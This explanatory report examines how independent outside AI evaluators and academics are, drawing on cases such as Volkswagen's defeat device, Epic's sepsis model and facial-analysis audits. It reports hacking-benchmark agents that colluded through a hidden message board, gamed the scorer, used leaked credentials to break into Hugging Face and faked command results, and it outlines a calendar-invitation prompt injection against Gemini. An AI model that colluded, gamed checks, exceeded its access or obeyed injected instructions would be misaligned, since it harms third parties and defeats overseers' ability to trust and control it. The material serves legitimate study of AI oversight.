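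Only two projects reached a high level of independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied speech recognition using about 20 hours of time on grant-funded chips. SAfriSenti, a South African project on detecting sentiment in text, used university hardware, some rented computing and volunteers. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure reached partial independence at most.

That last result is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects found through public documents are also too few to support statistical conclusions. The cases are more useful as examples of what researchers can do on a small budget. Sunbird and SAfriSenti cost little because their questions didn't require a leading commercial model. An academic who wants to test one would find it harder to be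 independent on a similar budget.

Government institutes can be dependent too. Between November 2024 and July 2025, an international network of state testing bodies published three joint tests of AI models. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third test, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three. The same is true of Canada, a wealthy country, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation. Either country may have chosen its role. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed.

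This division of labour can leave mistakes uncorrected. In the third test, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but the lead institutes controlled the scoring tools. The records don't show whether giving Kenya more control would have prevented the errors.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

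In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could hack. In ExploitGym, an AI agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be cut off from each other. By accident, an estimated 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of what happened next.

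Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. On 8 July, one began leaving messages there in the names of folders it created. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained its flag this way, so many of them worked together on ways to fool the scorer.

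On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets, got Hugging Face's servers to run their code and moved further into the company's systems. About 700 agents took part. Their written reasoning suggests they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway.

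### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to investigate. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published 91 pages on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

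OpenAI chose the investigators. It paid them no fee but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had proposed in an earlier article. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

The agreement ruled out several subjects that could have embarrassed OpenAI more than the ones it allowed. The investigators could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. They also could not study how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

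About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. The investigators could read what the model had written in July, but they couldn't change the task and see whether it would do the same thing. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too.

The investigators had more than a thousand transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though the same model had powered about 5% of the attackers. Sol's analyses often favoured the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no specific case of Sol lying but couldn't rule it out.

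OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty to be published, so the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators were free to disclose the terms of the inquiry. They stated that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

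### What the inquiry found anyway

Despite these terms, the inquiry showed how many agents had worked together, how they had divided the work, and why they attacked Hugging Face. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises the company's own report for including almost none of the models' reasoning, which the outside report quotes at length.

The investigators also got OpenAI to give them more transcripts. For the first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first. To check that it was reasonably complete, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in it for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. This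 was a good test of whether the selection was misleading, though the list of messages had also come from OpenAI.

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked results. Agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, and it might have missed more skilful ones. An evaluator may therefore have to guard against tampering by the model even when the provider shares everything it has.

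A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that no other industry would call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and refuse access next time. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the researchers back to see more data.

The report deserves considerable trust on what the agents did, because the investigators saw raw records, tested whether they were complete, and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. It offers little evidence about how well OpenAI behaved. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI admitted in its own report that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. METR and Redwood couldn't say whether that admission was complete, because they had agreed not to judge the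 company's safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but OpenAI had engaged those advisers too.

The clearest sign of pressure comes from METR itself, which had reason to protect its relationship with OpenAI even without a threat. It wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that its staff knew the report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, although METR stands by its conclusions.

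The same concern can affect what evaluators say about access. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a test developer at METR said that whether METR could complain publicly about restrictions on a released model would depend on its agreement with the company. Another commenter thought METR had good reason to keep any special access quiet, because other groups might otherwise pester the companies for it.

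### Academics and the companies' money

A university researcher who tests a public model usually has more freedom than METR had at OpenAI. The researcher doesn't need the provider to appoint them, approve their questions or read the paper before publication. But the provider still controls the model and may also offer the researcher money, computing power or a future job.

Concern about such ties is older than ChatGPT. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argued that both industries used funding to look socially responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, steer scientists' research plans, and find academics receptive to their views.

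The comparison is a useful warning that a company doesn't need to falsify results if its grants can draw the best researchers towards topics that cannot hurt it. But similar funding methods don't prove similar effects, and a company may support a university because it wants good research or well-trained graduates. To show that company money distorts AI safety research, someone would have to compare the topics and findings of researchers who receive it with those of researchers who don't.

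Material dependence was common in the more recent African projects. Of the six teams that both controlled the design and ran models, four used free credits from technology companies. One of the four, Uhura, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on science questions and truthfulness in African languages. It used free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors were affiliated with a model provider. Adan and colleagues don't suggest that these ties changed the results, but they cite Meredith Whittaker's earlier argument that relying on industry infrastructure puts pressure on researchers even when nobody censors them.

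Computing credits for a single study are less worrying than credits a laboratory needs every year. Once the paper is out, the provider can't take back the computing used for it. A laboratory that plans to test every new model will have to apply for more credits, so it may put off the study most likely to annoy the provider.

Joint posts create a more direct conflict of interest. Someone employed by both a university and a provider may know far more than other academics about how the provider's model works. But the provider may have a say over what its employee publishes, and a critical paper could damage the employee's career there. A joint employee can do valuable AI research and still be unsuitable for checking the provider's safety claims.

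Hopes of employment are harder to detect than grants or free credits, because they won't appear in a paper's funding statement. A doctoral student who might soon earn many times a university salary at an AI company has a reason not to make enemies there. The prospect of a job can also encourage students to look for serious flaws, since finding one is a good way to impress a company that hires security researchers.

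The example of the engineering colleges in Gujarat suggests that keeping checkers from doing business with the companies they check is a better safeguard than a university's good name. The colleges were licensed auditors, of the kind that worked for the largest polluters. But the rules barred them from auditing the plants whose readings they repeated, so those plants couldn't reward them with future business. An AI regulator could similarly choose academics who have no current funding from the provider and agree not to work for it for some time afterwards.

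Having many academics also offers some protection, provided they don't all depend on the same company. Suppose five researchers separately find the same flaw, and each has a 50% chance of keeping quiet to protect a grant or a career. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five keep quiet is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. But if all five use the same provider's credits and the provider cancels the programme before they finish, all five studies may stop. A regulator that wants academics as a check should therefore consider how varied their funding is, as well as how many there are.

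### Four kinds of evaluator

The table shows the usual arrangement for each kind of evaluator, though individual contracts differ.

| | Academics | Nonprofit evaluators | Commercial auditors | State testing bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The researchers themselves | The provider, by agreeing to let them in | The provider, as the client | The government |
| Who pays? | Universities and grants, sometimes AI companies | Mostly donors, sometimes with free credits from providers | The provider | Taxpayers |
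| Who sets the questions? | The researchers | The evaluator and the provider together | The contract | The institute, within its government's priorities |
| Who controls the model and computing? | The provider controls closed models; researchers can run open-weight ones | Mostly the provider | Mostly the provider | The provider controls closed models; the institute may have its own computing |
| Who decides what to publish? | The researchers | The evaluator, often after the provider's redactions | Often the provider | The government |
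| Who can end the arrangement? | The provider or a funder | The provider | The provider | The government, or a provider that stops submitting models |

Commercial auditors appear the least independent in this comparison, but a law could change most of the entries in their column by having a regulator assign them and set their fees, as Gujarat did. The industry's own approach leaves more of the decisions to the companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that outsiders can add "robust methodological independence", but describes practices that its member companies use "where appropriate". A company that decides when an outside check is appropriate can avoid one when it expects bad results.

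Governments have endorsed the wider use of outside evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group behind the joint tests, calls them "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI". State testing bodies don't need a provider's money, but their own governments can put pressure on them, as when officials told CAISI to pause its public reports. An academic at a university with secure funding can keep publishing when a minister would rather they didn't, although governments also fund much university research.

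Academics are free to publish, but they don't have the evidence METR had. An outsider with an ordinary account could have studied GPT-5.6 Sol for months without learning that agents inside OpenAI were faking their own records. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes this as a choice between a few evaluators with deep access and a larger, more independent group with less. Open-weight models largely avoid this conflict between access and independence, since a provider can't take back weights that a university has already downloaded. To have both with a closed model, a university would need a right of access that the provider can't revoke over findings it dislikes.

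## What academic scrutiny has found

Academics have exposed serious problems in companies' products with far less access than METR had at OpenAI. Sometimes they needed only a product that anyone could buy or records that a hospital already kept. The companies' responses ranged from quick repairs to more than a year of denial.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars in the US as clean, and they had passed the official laboratory test for nitrogen oxides, gases that help form smog. In November 2012, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, asked for bids to test diesel cars on American roads. West Virginia University's engine laboratory won the contract, reportedly worth less than $100,000. According to the laboratory's own timeline, from CAFEE (2019), the nonprofit hoped to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could run cleanly. Nobody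 set out to find fraud, and Arvind Thiruvengadam, one of the engineers, recalled in MPR News' *How a little lab in West Virginia caught Volkswagen's big cheat* (2015) that the team was simply happy to be the first to test diesel cars on the road.

The team had five people, according to Green Car Reports' *These engineers uncovered the VW diesel emission scandal*. In spring 2013, they tested a BMW X5, a Volkswagen Passat and a Volkswagen Jetta in a laboratory and on the road. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the other 5 to 20 times, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the limit could be met.

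The engineers had measured far higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory, but they didn't know why. Volkswagen had written software that turned the emission controls fully on only when it recognised the conditions of an official test. The team presented its results at a public meeting in 2014, where Volkswagen's representatives questioned them. Daniel Carder, who led the team, said in Advanced BioFuels USA's *West Virginia Engineer Presented VW Emissions Findings a Year Ago* that he was surprised by the later uproar, because the findings had been public for nearly a year and a half.

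Two regulators, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board, took up the case. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but California's engineers tested repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. The regulators then said they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an explanation. On 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the university team delivered its final report, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the California regulator that they had used a "defeat device". Volkswagen could dispute a published measurement for all that time, but it couldn't sell new cars without approval.

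The laboratory was small but very experienced. According to Claims Journal (2015), its staff discovered in 1998 that more than 1.1 million trucks had passed factory inspections while polluting far more in use, and several engine makers agreed to a $1 billion settlement. The EPA had therefore known for 15 years that an engine could pass a laboratory test and fail on the road, yet a university team still found the problem in Volkswagen's cars first. This suggests that outsiders add something even to a regulator with its own laboratories, and that they need years of practice at a particular kind of measurement.

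### Epic's sepsis warnings

Epic Systems sells record-keeping software to hospitals. One add-on calculates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Epic told customers that the model's "area under the curve" was between 0.76 and 0.83. The area under the curve is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

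Researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospitals used the model, compared its scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), reported an area under the curve of only 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it caught, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged 38 patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have improved.

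Epic had identified sepsis cases partly from billing codes, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team discarded scores produced after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not useful to hospitals or patients.

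Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, then rebuilt the model. The 2022 version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic's spokesperson explained the change by saying that sepsis has no single accepted definition and that doctors had helped the company choose the best one. The study probably contributed to the overhaul, since the new definition addresses one of its main criticisms, but the spokesperson didn't credit the study in that explanation.

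The new version of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's areas under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86, while the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. False alarms remain a problem. With the new version's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

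The original complaint about timing has not been fully resolved either. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. Under the sepsis definition Epic now uses, the area under the curve was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician ordered a lactic acid test, an early sign that someone already suspected sepsis.

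In this case, academics got the vendor to improve its product, but nobody made hospitals stop using the old version. As of August 2025, more than four years after the Michigan study, over 100 healthcare organisations still used it. US regulation of such tools has also developed slowly. MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) notes that many sepsis tools had operated without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that a rival company, Bayesian Health, became the first to win clearance for continuous AI monitoring of sepsis. The FDA's clearance letter (2026) is dated 30 April 2026.

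### Companies that researchers named, and companies they didn't

In 2017, several companies sold software that guessed whether a face in a photograph belonged to a man or a woman, but they did not publish how its accuracy varied with skin colour. Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested the services of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs they had collected of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Their paper, *Gender Shades* (2018), reported error rates below 1% for lighter-skinned men at all three companies, but between 21% and 35% for darker-skinned women.

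Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019):

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
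| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions and cut their errors by 18 to 30 percentage points. The two companies that had not been named had error rates similar to those the named companies had a year earlier. This is unusually good evidence that public criticism changed companies' behaviour, because most success stories have no comparison group.

It isn't a controlled experiment, however. Nobody chose the named companies at random, and nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their software may have been improving too. The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have concentrated on formal portraits of politicians without improving as much on other pictures. Amazon objected that the researchers had tested an old version of its software, and that guessing a person's gender is a different task from identifying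 them.

In December 2019, the US standards institute, NIST, published its own study of how 189 face recognition algorithms performed across demographic groups, so a government body took over part of the auditing. In 2020, IBM left the general facial recognition business and Amazon stopped selling its software to police. Both decisions came during protests against police violence, so they can't be attributed to the audits alone. In 2022, Microsoft said it would withdraw the feature that guessed a person's gender.

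The method is also harder to apply to current models. When a tool outputs only "man" or "woman", each result is either right or wrong. A general-purpose model may describe a photograph in several paragraphs, and describe it differently the next time, so researchers have to decide what counts as an error before they can count errors.

### A calendar invitation that opened the shutters

Academics have also found faults in general-purpose AI systems that led a provider to act. In 2025, Google's assistant Gemini could read a user's calendar and email and control home devices. Users had to trust that it would follow their instructions and not a stranger's.

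In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that a stranger could take over Google's Gemini assistant by sending its user a calendar invitation. Two of them worked at universities in Israel and the third at the security company SafeBreach. They hid instructions in the invitation's title, which Gemini read when the user asked about the week's appointments. If the user later replied with something as ordinary as "thanks", Gemini could carry out the instructions. In demonstrations, the researchers used this to open a flat's window shutters and switch on its boiler.

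The researchers told Google in February 2025 and published in August, after Google had introduced several defences, including a system for detecting hidden instructions and more requests for the user's confirmation. A Google security manager told Wired that the research had sped up this work. Google was probably building some of these defences anyway, since security specialists had known about the general weakness for years. The researchers' demonstration was hard to dismiss, and Google could reduce the danger without withdrawing the product.

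### Who studies bias, energy and labour

Individual cases can't show how much academics contribute overall. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this for evaluations of social impact. They collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared after a release, including papers and leaderboards. They call all 248 sources third-party in the abstract, but explain in a footnote that outsiders produced 211, developers produced 17 about their own models, and 20 contained developers' results for both their own and other companies' models.

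The researchers scored each report on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 if it didn't mention an evaluation of the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers' reports about their own models averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outsiders' reports.

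That gap probably exaggerates the difference in quality. The researchers searched for outside papers evaluating each subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so a paper was unlikely to enter the sample unless it had something detailed to report. But a developer's release report scored zero for every subject it left out. The scores also measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, so a bad test described in detail could still earn a 3.

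The split between subjects is more informative:

| Subject | What developers reported | What outsiders added |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and unequal performance | Often little, and less on bias over time | Many of the most thorough studies |
| Sensitive content | More consistent than on other subjects | Many detailed studies |
| Environmental costs | A sharp fall after the third quarter of 2023 | Estimates that depend on figures from developers |
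| Labelling and moderation work | Something in about 8% of release reports | Almost nothing |

Outsiders contributed most on questions they could answer by using the model, and least on those that required a company's records. Only developers can say with authority where their training data came from, what the model cost, what infrastructure it runs on, and how many people labelled data and in which countries. Even estimating carbon emissions requires knowing where the data centre is, because some places have cleaner electricity than others. One interviewee complained that some computing companies won't reveal even a postcode.

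Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because they didn't want to look bad. Companies had published these figures before, so at least some could do so again. More academics wouldn't solve that problem, but a regulator with the power to demand records might.

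The study has limits as evidence about safety. Its sample excludes evaluations that providers ran jointly with bodies such as AISI and METR, because those mostly cover dangers like biological weapons. Some of its many co-authors disclose that they had worked on models or evaluations in the sample. The study shows that outsiders have done substantial work on the everyday harms of AI, but not whether they could do the same for catastrophic ones.

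### What the successful checks had in common

All four of the cases met the same conditions, in different ways:

| Case | What the researchers could test | What the test took | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | A legal limit on nitrogen oxides | Three cars and a few months' work | Regulators with power over sales |
| Epic | The accuracy that Epic reported to customers | Records from one university's hospitals | Epic |
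| Facial analysis | Whether the software labelled a face correctly | 1,270 photographs and customer access | The companies named |
| Gemini | Whether the assistant obeyed a stranger | User accounts and a calendar invitation | Google |

A testable public claim lets everyone agree on what would count as failure. Volkswagen could argue about why its cars had exceeded the emissions limit, but not about what the limit was. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) shows how much harder it is to agree on what counts as failure without a shared standard. In spring 2026, ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded requests about surveillance, and with 40 of 55 that used tricks to get round its safeguards. One request asked for the specifications of a hidden microphone network for a flat. Hussain warns that the requests were not a representative sample, so the results don't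 show how often ChatGPT would help with such requests in general. Some of the requests could come from someone with an ordinary technical job. OpenAI could accept every result and still deny that it had broken a promise, unless it had said precisely which requests the model should refuse.

The measurements were also cheap. The Michigan researchers used records their hospitals already had, and the photographs of politicians were on public websites. A contract worth less than $100,000 paid for the Volkswagen tests. The hacking test described earlier could cost up to $195,000 in computing for a single AI model. Academics on a small budget could repeat the Gemini study but not the hacking test, so their record on inexpensive questions is only weak evidence that they could answer expensive ones.

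None of the companies in these cases controlled whether the researchers could publish. Anyone can rent a car, so Volkswagen could not stop the engineers from driving one. Researchers who test AI models usually have less freedom. Stanford HAI reported in 2025 that none of seven leading AI developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research, and that companies' terms did not allow researchers to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, even to assess national security threats. Gebru was unusual because she worked for one of the companies she was testing and still published.

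Finally, someone had to be able to fix the problem and have a reason to do so. The pressure didn't always have to come from a regulator. Microsoft could retrain its software within months and advertise the improvement, so bad publicity was enough. Volkswagen would have had to admit to a crime and repair hundreds of thousands of cars, so it held out until regulators threatened its sales. Publicity seems to work best when the repair is cheap and the company can present the fault as an honest mistake. The most dangerous findings about AI models may be more like Volkswagen's case, because a provider might have to delay or withdraw its most valuable product.

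Meeting three of the conditions may not be enough for academic research to act as a check. In the Chatbot Arena study, researchers could test public ratings, obtain data and publish freely. But only the leaderboard's operators could change its rules, and they rejected much of the criticism.

### Checks that nobody retells

People remember these cases because something happened afterwards. They are less likely to remember a researcher who reported a flaw and heard nothing back, or one who tested a product and found that it worked as advertised.

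If writers retell the checks that led to action more often than the rest, readers can overestimate how often checks lead to action. Suppose academics carry out 200 checks and companies or regulators act on 20 of them. If journalists and later writers retell half of those 20 but only 2% of the other 180, readers will hear of ten checks that led to action and about four that didn't. They would conclude that more than 70% of academic checks lead to action, when the true figure is 10%.

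Counting every published test of a group of products gives a fairer picture. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, found 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. They combined the results for five tools:

| Epic tool | Epic's own result | Combined result of outside tests |
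|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year or so | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |

The sepsis model is better known, but outside tests of the deterioration tool almost exactly confirmed Epic's figure. That result is useful to a regulator too, because it suggests which of a company's claims need less attention. Performance also varied widely between hospitals, which the average doesn't show. The first sepsis model scored 0.72 at two of the hospitals in the review and 0.54, barely better than chance, at another. A single academic test, favourable or not, may therefore reflect the hospital where researchers ran it more than the product.

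Even this review can include only published research. Patel and colleagues think unfavourable results may be less likely to appear in journals, which would make the tools look better than they are. Publication could also make the tools look worse, because a surprising failure at a well-known company is easier to publish than confirmation that a tool works. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

Epic supplies records software to about 41% of the US inpatient market, and several of its tools guide urgent care. Yet the reviewers found only 22 suitable studies in more than seven years, including just two of the tool that predicts missed appointments. Hospitals employ many researchers who have both the data and a reason to care, but the review found only about three suitable studies a year. This suggests that the number of academics in a field is a poor guide to how much checking they will do.

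Outside tests of general-purpose models are also unevenly spread. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders mostly studied American models, followed by Chinese ones, probably because so many people use them. This is a sensible use of limited effort, but it leaves less popular models with little scrutiny. Academics choose their own subjects, so even if none has reported a serious fault in a model, a regulator can't assume there isn't one.

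## What access academics need and what they are allowed

Researchers who study a commercial AI model often need more access than its provider gives customers, and asking the model certain questions can break the provider's terms.

### What each kind of access reveals

With black-box access, a researcher can send a model questions and read its answers but can't see inside it. An ordinary ChatGPT account gives roughly this. This access is enough to show that a model gives biased answers, obeys a stranger's hidden instructions or helps with a dangerous request, because one clear example can prove any of these.

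Rare behaviour is much harder to study this way. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, a researcher who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the researcher would need to ask about 3,000 times.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. If the harmful answer is a single word, the researcher can read the 0.1% directly from one reply. For a longer answer, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of its words. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these probabilities also reduce random variation in test results.

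White-box access is full access to a model, including the numbers it computes on its way to an answer, the gradients that show how small changes would alter that answer, and the ability to train it further. Further training can help show whether a model that refuses to answer a question has the relevant knowledge. If a model refuses to discuss a dangerous virus, but discusses it expertly after a little extra training on harmless examples of following instructions, it already had the knowledge. A black-box tester might have recorded the refusal as ignorance.

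*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes a contest that suggests how much access can matter. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team limited to the ordinary programming interface failed.

Outsiders also need information and time. Customers reach a model through filters, so a tester who doesn't know how the filters work can't tell whether the model or a filter refused a request. Limits on how many requests an account may send can prevent a tester from collecting enough answers for a reliable result. Providers regularly replace their models, so a researcher who wants to repeat a test needs continued access to the old version.

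### Three levels for the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, asks providers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It doesn't specify what that means in practice, but refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "other more innovative processes". In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to match:

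| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Matching standard | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A model with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative processes | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the test results |

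The match is the researchers' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. One of them works for Pour Demain, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, yet the scheme is fairly lenient. At AL1, a provider could satisfy the Code by giving evaluators little more access than customers get, although evaluators would get it before release.

The length of access can matter as much as the level of access. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Good tests need debugging and repeating, so evaluators with white-box access for four days might learn less than evaluators with black-box access for 20 or more working days, the long end of the scale used by Charnock and colleagues.

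### An experiment with three resources

People usually argue about access alone. Goyal, Cen and Ho, who work at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, asked in November 2026 how far more data or computing power could make up for less access. They simulated an auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, that learns to do an audit from examples with known answers. They then varied three resources:

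- **Access.** At the lowest level, the probe saw only the model's final output. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind it. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output, starting from the output end.
- **Data.** This was the number of questions the auditor could ask, or the number of recorded replies it could study.
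- **Computing power.** This was the size of the probe, measured by its number of adjustable parameters.

For each combination, they trained the probe 64 times with different random choices and tested it on cases it had not seen. They did this for three audit tasks:

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does a model treat two groups? | Did the provider report the model's real answer? | Is a model's reply a lie? |
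| Models tested | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24–72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4–100 questions per estimate | 1–1,400 questions per model | 100–3,000 recorded replies per model |
| Probe size | 500–200,000 parameters | 500–100,000 parameters | About 1,200–30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

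### Why fairness audits needed little access

In the first task, each classifier sorted people into two categories, as a bank's software might when it approves or rejects loans. The probe had to estimate the fairness gap:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

If the software approved 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap would be 0.15.

For all but the smallest probes, asking more questions reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of questions. Access to the model's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

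This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. A black-box tester can already see those outputs, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. Suppose a model outputs "yes" for about half of each group. If a tester asks *n* questions, split evenly between the groups, the measured gap has a standard error of 1/√*n*, which is 0.10 for 100 questions and 0.01 for 10,000. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many questions, and looking inside the model is a poor substitute for asking them.

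Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of facial analysis software fits this pattern, since they would probably have gained little from seeing the software's internal calculations.

### Where internal access was decisive

In the second task, the auditor asked about one case, but a dishonest provider sometimes returned the model's response to a different case. The probe had to detect the substitution.

With access to only the final answers, the probe did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries allowed. Its area under the curve, the measure used earlier for Epic's sepsis model, stayed at about 0.50. On average, adding the raw score behind each answer raised this by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer, nearest the input, added 0.05.

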